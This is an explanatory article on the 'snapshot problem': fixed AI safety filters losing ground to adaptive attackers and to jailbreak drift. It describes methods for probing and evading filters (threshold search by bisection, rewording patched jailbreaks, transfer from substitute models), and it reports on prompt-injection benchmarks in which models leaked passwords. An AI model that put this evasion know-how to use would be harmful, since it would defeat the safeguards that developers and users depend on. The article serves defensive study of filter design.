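# Adaptive adversaries and the snapshot problem in AI safety filters

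## What a safety filter is, and what stays fixed when it is deployed

A safety filter is a classifier or rule that screens an AI model's inputs, outputs or both, and blocks material that the developer does not want the model to handle. Researchers often call it a guardrail. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rely on filters particularly against serious misuse, such as seeking help with biological or chemical weapons or with breaking into computer systems. A filter stays the same between updates, while people trying to get past it can try again, learn from each result and tell others what worked. Some researchers therefore conclude that a fixed filter will always lag behind its attackers.

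Filters are separate from the refusals that developers train into the model itself, which are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor runs in production and gives practical reasons for using a filter as well as trained refusals. Retraining a large model is expensive, and without a filter, nothing else stops a user who gets past the model's refusals. A filter can be a much smaller model (Sangfor's has 1.7 billion parameters) that the operator can replace without changing the large one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers of protection for GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection of abuse. Only the classifiers are safety filters.

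### Where a filter sits

An input classifier reads the user's message before the model answers it. An output classifier reads the answer, often as the model produces it, so that it can stop the answer partway. Anthropic's original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one of each. Separate classifiers can miss an exchange that is plainly harmful as a whole, because the request and the answer can each look innocent on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced them with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Its first version needed about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers, because a larger model now had to check the output.

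*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sorts filters into those that apply rules, those that use statistical models and those that ask another language model to judge. One early filter measured how improbable a text was, which caught the gibberish that some automated attacks produced but was of little use against attacks in readable prose. The model in OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* judges content directly against a written policy. That takes time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal version assesses.

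A probe is a filter that needs less computation because it uses numbers the language model already produces. For every token (a word or fragment of a word), the model computes intermediate numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them instead of on text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that a probe can therefore score every token during generation and flag harm in the middle of an answer. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. However, Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained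 on short inputs did badly on long ones, a problem Google DeepMind had to address before it could use probes in Gemini.

Operators usually chain these parts together. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. The probe can be set to flag too much because a flag leads to a second check rather than an immediate refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a variant in which the probe pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check determines whether it resumes or stops for good.

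### The attacks, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to withhold. Most jailbreaks work for only some requests. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker. Definitions differ on how wide that range must be. Cunningham and colleagues require success on a majority of target questions within one domain, while OpenAI requires success on many different prohibited requests without redesigning the jailbreak for each.

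A prompt injection is an attack on the user. Someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the instructions make the model act against the user's wishes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this indirect prompt injection. It also describes a direct kind, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. This is close to a jailbreak, since the attacker and the user are the same person.

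The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, but studies define it differently. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of attempts that get past the filter and also draw harmful output from the model. They count separately the share that merely get past the filter, because the model may still refuse a request that the filter let through. Other studies count goals instead of attempts. If an attacker has ten goals, tries a hundred times at each and succeeds once at each, the rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by goals. OpenAI's test of persistent attackers on Astra is closer to counting goals, since the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if all *n* fail.

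### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most trained filters produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold that turns the score into a decision. Kramár and colleagues write the rule for a probe as σ(*f*(*X*) + *b*) > τ, where *X* is the activations, *f* is the calculation the probe has learned, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that scales the result to between 0 and 1. The filter intervenes if the score exceeds the threshold τ.

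Two rates measure a filter's errors. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through. If the way the filter scores inputs stays the same, lowering the threshold can reduce the false negative rate but may also raise the false positive rate.

Because harmful requests are rare, low error rates can be misleading. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 1 in 100,000 of them harmful, and its filter has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 5%.

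| | Blocked | Let through | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The filter misses 5 harmful exchanges and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. It catches 95% of harmful exchanges, but because they are so rare, fewer than 1 in 100 of its blocks stops anything harmful. Psychologists call overlooking this rarity the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives a milder example, in which 8 of every 100 queries are malicious and a detector correctly classifies 90% of both malicious and harmless queries. Only 44% of the queries it flags are malicious.

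An operator could reduce the 5 daily misses by tightening the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that this cuts them to 1 and raises the false positive rate to 1%, though the actual trade-off varies by filter. The filter would then block about 100,000 harmless exchanges a day, with 22,500 more blocked for each additional harmful one it stops. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) points to sensitive fields where legitimate discussion overlaps with harmful material, and Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with a cyberattack look very much like common requests for help with defence. A stricter filter therefore disproportionately obstructs security engineers and biologists. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* that Astra's extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

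The numbers in the example are invented but plausible. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to block 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. An earlier version had refused 0.38%, which they say limited its use. At 10 million exchanges a day, that rate would mean 38,000 daily refusals. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5.6 monitors caught 94.8% of the biology cases in its evaluation and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. It made that evaluation hard on purpose, so ordinary misuse may be easier to catch. The rate of harmful exchanges is the least certain number in the example. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would break its harassment policy, and attempts at weapons work are probably much rarer.

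A false negative rate is an average over the harmful inputs the operator tested. It applies to a determined person only if that person's inputs resemble the test set, and someone who has just been blocked has good reason to send something different.

### Three things that can be a snapshot

The snapshot problem is that a filter reflects the attacks known when its developers built it, while attackers keep adapting after deployment. The name is not standard. Other terms in the literature include static guardrails, static evaluation and drift (change over time in the inputs a filter receives, whether or not anyone is targeting it). Even "static" is an unreliable search term, because Wang and colleagues apply it to any filter that analyses an input without altering it, so even a filter retrained daily would count as static. The terms also refer to different things, which can become outdated independently.

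The most common complaint concerns the attacks in the training data. Ming and colleagues describe most deployed filters as "trained once and frozen at release", and *DARWIN* (2026), which presents a filter trained against an evolving attacker, makes the same complaint about rival filters. Ming and colleagues distinguish two gaps that appear after release. A familiar harmful request may arrive in a form that resembles no attack in the training data, or a request in an ordinary form may involve a new harm, such as a type of misinformation that nobody had thought to include. A filter with old training data may still catch either kind of request by generalising to attacks it was not trained on, but this is not guaranteed.

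A second candidate is the decision rule, which consists of the filter's own weights and its threshold. Keeping this rule fixed can cause errors even without an attacker. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. They made 18 such comparisons in two groups of nine. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The share at least doubled in eight comparisons in the first group and two in the second. In one other comparison it fell by half or more, leaving the filter laxer than its operator had intended. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so a check of ranking alone would not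 have revealed that the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. These results don't show how often this happens in practice. OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each model, and an operator who does that avoids the situation Shire and Kim set up.

Finally, the test that certified the filter can be a snapshot. Ming and colleagues observe that the usual benchmarks are largely fixed collections, so a filter may score well on them and still fail against threats that appeared later. OpenAI's "static jailbreak evaluations" of Astra, for example, use attacks written in advance and not changed in response to the defence. OpenAI reports them separately from its tests with attackers who adjust as they go. The same problem arose earlier in computer security. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, a certificate applies to one exact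 version. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how such evaluations fail, points out that once the vendor releases its first security patch, customers must choose between the certified version with a known hole and the repaired version without a certificate.

A test result can therefore become outdated when either the product or the attacks change. This is also true of AI systems. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain that developers update closed models without announcing it, often patching them as soon as someone reports an attack, so outsiders cannot tell whether an earlier finding still applies.

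### The argument in five premises

The case against fixed filters is usually stated briefly. Ming and colleagues write that new attacks leave static filters "perpetually a step behind", and Cunningham and colleagues remark that adversaries typically develop new attacks to get round defences that used to work. The full argument has five premises.

1. The filter's decision rule stays the same between updates.
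2. Some harmful inputs pass it.
3. Attackers can try repeatedly and learn from the results.
4. Finding an input that passes costs an attacker less than it is worth, and happens faster than the operator can repair the filter.
5. An input that passes gives the attacker what they wanted.

Therefore attackers outpace the filter.

The second premise is true of any filter with a false negative rate above zero. On its own, it implies that the filter misses about the same number of exchanges each day, 5 in the example. The third premise introduces the adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the particular defence and the results of earlier attempts. Such an attacker can probe the filter, which means sending it inputs to learn from what it blocks and allows. Under the first premise, the rule stays fixed, so what the attacker learns remains true, and an input that got past the filter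 once will probably do so again for anyone who receives a copy.

These three premises imply only that someone who keeps trying may find a way through, not how long that takes or why anyone would bother. The fourth premise addresses both questions with two comparisons, which can give different results. The first compares the resources an attack requires with what the attacker gains. The second compares the time needed to find an attack with the operator's response, which determines the exposure time. Exposure time is the period from an attack's first successful use to the deployment of a fix, and it consists of the time to detect the attack and the time to repair the filter. An attack might take few resources to find but be fixed by the next day, or take so many that hardly anyone attempts it but keep working for months.

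The fifth premise links bypassing the filter to causing harm. It is easy to overlook because "bypassing the filter" sounds like success. The model may still refuse what the filter allowed, as the two rates that Wang and colleagues keep apart show. Even a full answer may be only one of many that the attacker needs.

A filter that attackers outpace may still stop 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges in an ordinary day, most of them from people who give up at the first refusal. But if all five premises hold, it cannot keep out attackers who persist for as long as a repair takes.

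## What an attacker learns by probing a filter

The third premise, that attackers can try repeatedly and learn from the results, contains two claims. Repetition helps even an attacker who learns nothing, because the filter could make a mistake on any attempt. Learning helps only if the attacker can use the filter's responses to choose a better next attempt. The two claims need separate evidence because they lead to very different estimates of how many attempts an attacker needs.

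### Four kinds of attacker

Some attackers only reuse old attacks, such as a jailbreak posted online. Others vary their input at random until a version passes. Adaptive attackers use each result to choose the next input. The most capable attackers adapt and also know how the filter works, perhaps down to its weights.

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how algorithms learn from data, would class both attackers who reuse old attacks and attackers who retry at random as oblivious adversaries. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes a game in which a player chooses an action *x*ₜ in each round *t*, and an adversary's function *f*ₜ determines the player's loss. An oblivious adversary's function depends only on the current action, while an adaptive adversary's can also depend on all the player's earlier actions. *Policy Regret in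 Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather prediction as an example of the oblivious case and competition in the stock market as an example of the adaptive one.

The adaptive adversary's advantage comes from memory. Arora and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee results close to those of the best single action against every adaptive adversary with unlimited memory. Some strategies can if the adversary remembers only a fixed number of rounds. The usual way of scoring a strategy also fails here, because it estimates how a different action would have done by assuming that the adversary would have behaved the same way. An operator who judges a new filter by running last month's traffic through it makes that assumption about attackers.

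Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, a small piece of information that users can easily change, has to stay secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, applies Kerckhoffs's principle and calls it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the model, while a "black-box" attacker does not know its internals but may be able to send it inputs and see its decisions. A defence that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, but one that withstands black-box attackers will not necessarily withstand white-box ones.

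Filters are only partly comparable to ciphers. A filter's closest equivalent to a key is its weights and threshold. New weights require retraining, and every decision the filter makes reveals a little about the current ones, whereas a good cipher does not leak its key through ordinary use. Researchers also disagree about how strong an attacker a test should assume. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that an unconstrained attacker can typically get past any defence, and so is more useful for a sanity check than as a realistic threat. Most people who attack a commercial chatbot have black-box access, meaning they see little beyond whether they got an answer.

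### What retrying does on its own

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of getting past the filter, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance of at least one success grows with *n* as follows.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
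| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% |

A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts will therefore probably fail against someone who makes a thousand of them, even if that person learns nothing along the way. Software can easily send a thousand messages, so this weakness is serious if the assumptions hold.

A filter with fixed weights and a fixed threshold normally gives the same text the same score, so an attacker gains nothing by resending it and has to vary it in ways that change the score. The chance of success may differ greatly between targets, and for some it may be zero. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. In a system that works through a graphical interface, with extended thinking switched on, a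 single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The formula predicts a much higher success rate. With *p* at 17.8%, it gives 98% after 20 attempts and near certainty after 200. The most likely reason for the gap is that 17.8% is an average over easy and hard targets. In the extreme case, where 17.8% of targets fell every time and the rest never did, the average would be the same but retrying would achieve nothing. Whenever targets differ in difficulty, using the average in the formula overstates how often blind retrying succeeds. But a run of failures is weak evidence that a target is safe, because an attack with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail 200 times in a row 82% of the time.

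### Why feedback does better than chance

Suppose a simplified filter gives every input a score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above a hidden threshold. An attacker can produce an input with any score, and higher-scoring inputs are more useful to them. The attacker therefore wants an input that scores just below the threshold, say within 0.001 of it.

An attacker who picks scores at random has a 0.1% chance of landing in that range each time, and so about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, as in the table. An attacker who uses the filter's answers can try 0.5 first. If that passes, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 1, and the next try is 0.75. If 0.75 fails, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each answer halves the range, so after ten answers it is 1/1,024 wide, and the attacker is certain to know an input that passes and is within 0.001 of the threshold.

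Real filters use many features at once. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied linear classifiers, which block a message if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way. Their attacker starts from an ideal message, such as the spam that would sell the most, and looks for a version that gets through the filter while losing as little of its value as possible.

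Lowd and Meek proved that if the features are continuous, the attacker can find a message whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any ε above zero. They also proved that if each feature is either present or absent and every change has the same cost, the attacker can find a message whose cost is at most twice the minimum. In both cases the number of queries is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. The attacker can find these messages without reconstructing the filter. With present-or-absent features, even working out whether a particular feature can ever change the decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

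These proofs assume that the attacker knows what the features are, can submit any combination of them, and begins with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows. They also assume that every answer is correct and that the filter does not change during the search. Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against noisy or frequently retrained filters.

A polynomial number of queries can still be a lot of messages. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who could add or disguise words from a fixed list. With a list of 23,000 words, the median search took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000. The spammer typically had to change 10 to 34 words, and in more than half of the searches the number of changes was within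 17% of the minimum. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the search never found a starting point. Lowd and Meek designed their methods to be easy to analyse, and they note that a spammer who knew the field could need far fewer queries.

Lowd and Meek's result may not apply to language model filters, which are generally not linear. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends it to filters whose blocked or allowed region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, but a neural network's regions may not be convex. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that allows only two messages, where an attacker who knows the less useful one can find the other only by luck or by an exponentially long search. Even linear probes fall outside their proofs, because the attacker writes text and cannot directly set the activations that a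 probe takes as input. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how many attempts a modern filter will withstand, but it does show that keeping the weights secret is not enough to protect a filter whose answers are informative.

### When the answers are scarce or noisy

Attackers often get less than a clean yes or no. Someone who receives a refusal may not know whether the filter blocked the request or the model declined it, and these call for different changes. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure the cost of poor feedback. Suppose that an attacker must identify which of *K* equally likely possibilities is true, with an error rate of at most ε, and that each answer carries *I* bits of information. The number of queries must then be at least

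((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

With a thousand possible thresholds, an error rate of 1% and one bit of information per answer, an attacker needs at least 9 queries to find the threshold, close to the ten needed when repeatedly halving the range. If each answer gives a tenth of a bit, the minimum rises to 89.

Random errors in a filter's answers also reduce how much an attacker learns from each one. If 10% of the answers are wrong, each carries about 0.53 bits, and the attacker needs roughly twice as many as with an error-free filter. If 40% are wrong, each carries about 0.03 bits and the attacker needs about 34 times as many, but a filter that is wrong that often is useless. Withholding the reason for a refusal also limits what attackers learn and does less damage to the filter, though legitimate users won't know why they were refused either.

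Kaneko and Baldwin tested how the information a model reveals affects the number of queries an attacker needs, using jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack on seven language models. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full written reasoning needed a few dozen. For adaptive attackers, doubling the information in each answer roughly halved the number of queries. Attackers who only paraphrased their requests needed far more queries and could not make full use of the extra information. The experiments targeted the models themselves, so the exact counts may not apply to separate filters.

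### Fixed tests wear out

Statisticians have found a similar problem where nobody intends any harm. Researchers often set aside part of their data, called a holdout set, to check conclusions drawn from the rest. In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *The reusable holdout* what happens when an analyst uses the same holdout repeatedly and lets each result guide the next step. They generated 10,000 data points for exploration and 10,000 for the holdout. Each point had 10,000 attributes and a randomly chosen label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same holdout, where its reported accuracy was over 63%.

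The analyst had learned from each check which accidental patterns the two sets shared, and the final classifier consisted of those patterns. An attacker who keeps whatever changes get past a filter similarly collects the filter's accidental mistakes. According to *The Generic Holdout*, a data set of *n* samples can support a number of questions exponential in *n* if nobody bases a question on earlier answers, but only a number proportional to *n* if analysts base questions on earlier answers without taking precautions.

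Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what each answer reveals. Their method compares the result on the exploration data with the result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it reports the exploration result, which the analyst already knows. Otherwise it reports the holdout result with a little random noise added. This raises the number of misleading patterns the holdout can catch to about *n*², which is a great improvement but still far less than exponential.

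Cohen and Stemmer (2026) prove in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* that a related limit is unavoidable in a problem closer to filtering. A system compresses a vector with many entries into *k* numbers using a fixed, secret linear rule, then uses those numbers to estimate the vector's length (its norm). If the queries don't depend on earlier answers, the system can handle a number of them exponential in *k*. An adaptive attacker who sees only the estimates can force frequent errors with about *k*² queries, up to a logarithmic factor. This holds even if the system has unlimited computing power, knows the attacker's method and changes how it produces its estimates after every query, as long as the compression rule stays the same.

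This is relevant to the first premise as well as the third. Operators can try to frustrate attackers by frequently adjusting a filter's final decision rule without changing the underlying model. In Cohen and Stemmer's setting, this delays failure only up to the *k*² limit. But their theorem is about vector lengths, and nobody has proved an equivalent for filters that classify text.

### The "Adaptive Adversaries" benchmark

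In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured the value of feedback using language models as both attacker and defender. They wrote 21 scenarios in which the defending model has a job, such as drafting support replies, assessing a vendor or reviewing a conference paper, and the attacker supplies part of the text it reads. An automatic check determines whether the attack worked, for example by looking for a protected password in the output. Eleven scenarios involve indirect prompt injection, six involve leaks of private data, and four cover other failures, such as approving vulnerable code.

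Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as defender. Each pairing ran five battles per scenario, for 945 in total. A battle lasted up to 15 rounds and stopped at the first success. The attacker saw its own earlier inputs, the defender's replies and feedback from the automatic check. The defender had no memory because it received every input in a new session, much like a filter that judges each exchange alone. The attack success rate is the share of battles in which an attempt succeeded. Each column below is for one defender.

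| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

All three defenders would have looked almost perfect in a test of only the first round, and the attackers' overall success rate was still rising at round 15. Jain and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%. Those rates imply 13 more successes, apparently the 13 battles in the full paper that ended on an event its main success check does not count.

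The table alone doesn't show whether attackers learned from earlier attempts or eventually got lucky. If every attempt had the first-round success rate of 0.3%, blind retrying would succeed in about 5% of battles after 15 rounds, less than half the observed 11.4%. But only three attacks succeeded in the first round, too few for a reliable rate. Jain and colleagues therefore compared attackers directly on three scenarios, giving each 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those who could not won none of 36. The sample is small, and the true rate without history could be as high as about 10%, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

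Memory also helps the defender. In another experiment on three scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender could remember earlier rounds. It fell further, to 14.8%, when the attacker's instructions were also rewritten to suit a continuing conversation. A filter that judges each exchange alone lacks this advantage, and a model loses it whenever the attacker can start a new session.

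The weaknesses that attackers found were often specific to one model. Opus revealed a password from another user's session in 9 of 15 battles, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each did so once. Gemini accepted a paper because of forged reviewer scores in 8 of 15 battles, and the other two never did. In a follow-up test, defenders received an extra paragraph instructing them to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. This stopped all the forged-score attacks, but passwords leaked exactly as often as before. In six of the 21 scenarios, no attack succeeded.

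The benchmark is limited evidence about filters. Its defenders are models doing a job, and their failures include being persuaded, which is different from a classifier scoring an attack too low. Attackers also had an advantage that outsiders rarely get, which was feedback from the automatic check. But the attacking models sometimes refused to produce an attack, and a determined person would not.

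### Every attempt leaves a record

Operators can log the attempts an attacker uses to learn about a filter, and these logs are more useful when the attacker needs many attempts. Fifteen messages look much like an ordinary user rephrasing a question, but the tens of thousands that Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer often needed would be conspicuous. An operator could respond by banning the account or looking for patterns across many accounts.

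An attacker can avoid those logs by practising elsewhere. Someone with a copy of the filter can probe it privately without limit, which is one reason to follow Kerckhoffs and assume the design is known. Without a copy, the attacker has to practise on a different system and hope the same attacks work on the target. Jain and colleagues tested this by replaying 62 successful sequences of inputs unchanged. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two models.

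That average combines very different results for different pairs of models. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attacker who practises on a substitute may therefore not know how well the sequences will transfer until the first attempt on the real target, which the operator can see.

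## How a fixed filter loses accuracy as jailbreaks change

A filter can lose accuracy even if nobody targets it specifically. Many jailbreak users copy prompts that other people developed against a popular chatbot and posted online, and the prompts in circulation change from month to month. A filter trained on prompts from the spring therefore receives different ones in the autumn.

### Moves and countermoves since 2022

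The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) traces the word "jailbreak" to 2007, when owners of the first iPhone began removing Apple's restrictions. Chatbot users adopted the word soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts for *Do Anything Now*. People had shared these prompts between December 2022 and December 2023, mainly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Most of these people were amateurs, and 79% of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks posted only one. But the users of 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active posted 36 over 250 days.

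Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts by wording into 131 families. The 91% of families with fewer than nine prompts lasted 42 days on average, while the larger ones lasted 208. In the earliest large family, users asked the model to play a character that ignored the model's rules. Those prompts circulated from January to October 2023 and then stopped, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against them. The next large family combined role-play with several other kinds of deception, and its prompts were about twice as long.

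New jailbreak families usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One took more than 100 days to spread beyond Discord, apparently because its users asked each other to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection. A developer who gathered training data from the websites would have started training weeks or months behind.

Developers responded by updating their models. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the eleven largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They measured the attack success rate, which they defined as the share of responses that answered a forbidden question instead of refusing or merely describing the topic. It averaged 68.5% for the March 2023 version, 67.1% for June and 10.3% for November. Without a jailbreak, the November model answered about 42% of the same questions,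 partly because the list included topics such as legal advice and political lobbying. Adding a well-known jailbreak therefore made it less likely to answer. The model also refused simple arithmetic placed inside one of these prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

Attackers could partly undo this patch by lightly rewording their prompts. Rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and the rate for the most effective prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Improving on a prompt's original rate typically took fewer than ten attempts. The patch remained partly effective, since even the best of these rewording methods left the average well below March's 68.5%.

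Separate filters were less effective in 2023. Shen and colleagues added three to the March version of GPT-3.5. The best, OpenAI's moderation service, lowered the average jailbreak success rate by only 9.1 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9 points.

Meanwhile, researchers were automating the attacks. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people with different levels of expertise wrote jailbreaks, then used the findings to build a prototype jailbreak generator. Of the other programs, some needed access to a model's weights and some needed only its replies. Shen and colleagues point out that many started from prompts people had already shared.

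By 2025, developers were training classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, specifically against jailbreaks, and expert attackers were increasingly disguising their text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers to hide both the request and the answer, and some combined several techniques. Defences also improved. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that one model took experts about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier, but the institute had still found weaknesses in every system it examined.

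### A detector tested over ten months

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how this turnover affects a filter that stays the same. Their data set contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless queries come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers used the first month of data to train a 3-billion-parameter language model to detect jailbreaks, then tested it on the next nine months without further training. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If all 100 daily harmful exchanges in the earlier example were jailbreaks, the filter would go from missing one every five days to missing five or six a day.

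The jailbreaks in this data set are partly simulated. About 3,000 are copies of 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts at random for each day, with about half the draws favouring prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favouring those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They attached a different harmful request to each copy. Another 900 or so came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet and colleagues checked and mostly discarded. The detector's decline therefore depends heavily on when a small number of prompts became popular. With roughly 400 jailbreaks a month, a false negative rate of 5.5% means about 20 misses, and one or two popular prompts could account for most of them.

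The results use two false positive rates, so figures measured at different rates are not directly comparable. This table gives the share of jailbreaks each system missed.

| System | Period | Missed at 0.1% false positives | Missed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | Whole test | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Fixed after the first month | Last month | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | Whole test | 0.3% | 0.2% |
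| Retrained weekly on its own labels | Last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | Whole test | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Separate monitor for new attacks | Whole test | not reported | 4.1% |

The filter that was retrained on its own labels started with the same month of human-labelled data. Each week it classified the new inputs, and Piet and colleagues retrained it as if those classifications were correct. It did as well as a filter retrained on human labels because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's version to detect nearly all of the following week's attacks.

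Self-training worked less well when the filter started with less labelled data. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of labelled data and retrained the filter monthly on its own labels, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. A fixed filter trained on the same initial data missed 4.5%, so self-training made almost no difference. A filter retrained with human labels missed 0.2%.

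The separate monitor classifies a prompt by its effect instead of its wording. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the new answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak. Its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months, presumably because the purpose of a jailbreak does not change when its wording does. However, the 4.1% in the table covers only jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer. The monitor missed 18.5% of all attempts. It also runs only after the model has answered, so it is better suited to alerting analysts to new attacks than to blocking them.

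### Drift without anyone aiming at the filter

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, so their study measures drift rather than adaptation to the filter. Jailbreak writers in 2023 were trying to beat the refusals of ChatGPT and similar models. As developers patched those models, the prompts that still worked looked less and less like February's. This made the detector less accurate, even though none of the writers had encountered it.

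Drift alone degraded the fixed filter, even without the third premise, that attackers learn from repeated attempts. But the damage was gradual and limited. After nine months the fixed detector still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks, and monthly retraining, starting from the full first month of labelled data, would have recovered nearly all of the loss.

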